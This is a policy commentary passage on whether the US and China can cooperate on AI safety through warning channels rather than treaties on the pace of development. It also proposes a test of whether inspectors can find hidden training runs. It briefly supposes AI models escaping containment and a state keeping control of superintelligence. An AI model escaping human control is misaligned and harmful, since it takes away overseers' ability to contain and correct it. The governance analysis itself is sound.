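Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that the two countries can cooperate on safety even though each fears falling behind if it slows down. Both would benefit from stopping an AI cyberattack before it spreads through shared software and other countries, and the United States doesn't have to trust China or share its best models to get that benefit.

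Sharing safety information is easier to sustain than a limit on the pace of AI development, because a warning can help both sides even while they race. But a study of nuclear safety cooperation, also covered in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found that sharing complex safety technology required a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A good test of whether an AI model can hack power stations might likewise teach the other side how to do it. In some theoretical models of racing, countries also respond to safer technology by going faster. And a warning channel offers no protection against a rival that deliberately builds superintelligence and keeps control of it.

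Evidence that inspectors can't find hidden projects would favour this approach over a treaty. A government could test this fairly cheaply by hiding large training runs in its own data centres and challenging a team to find them, using only the records and visits a treaty would allow. If the team missed most of the runs big enough to matter, a treaty would mainly restrain whichever side was honest. If the team found nearly all of them, that would remove one of the strongest objections to a treaty.

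The value of narrow cooperation would also depend on the kind of accidents that occur. It could prevent a good deal of harm if most are escapes that engineers can contain after a quick warning, and if both governments use the channel promptly. It would be much less useful if accidents spread faster than officials can react.

Zhang and Du's view also depends on neither government changing its mind about slowing down. China rejected the idea in September, but Singer thinks its position may well change as Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. A Chinese offer to accept limits on its training runs, with inspections, would be strong evidence that a treaty is possible.
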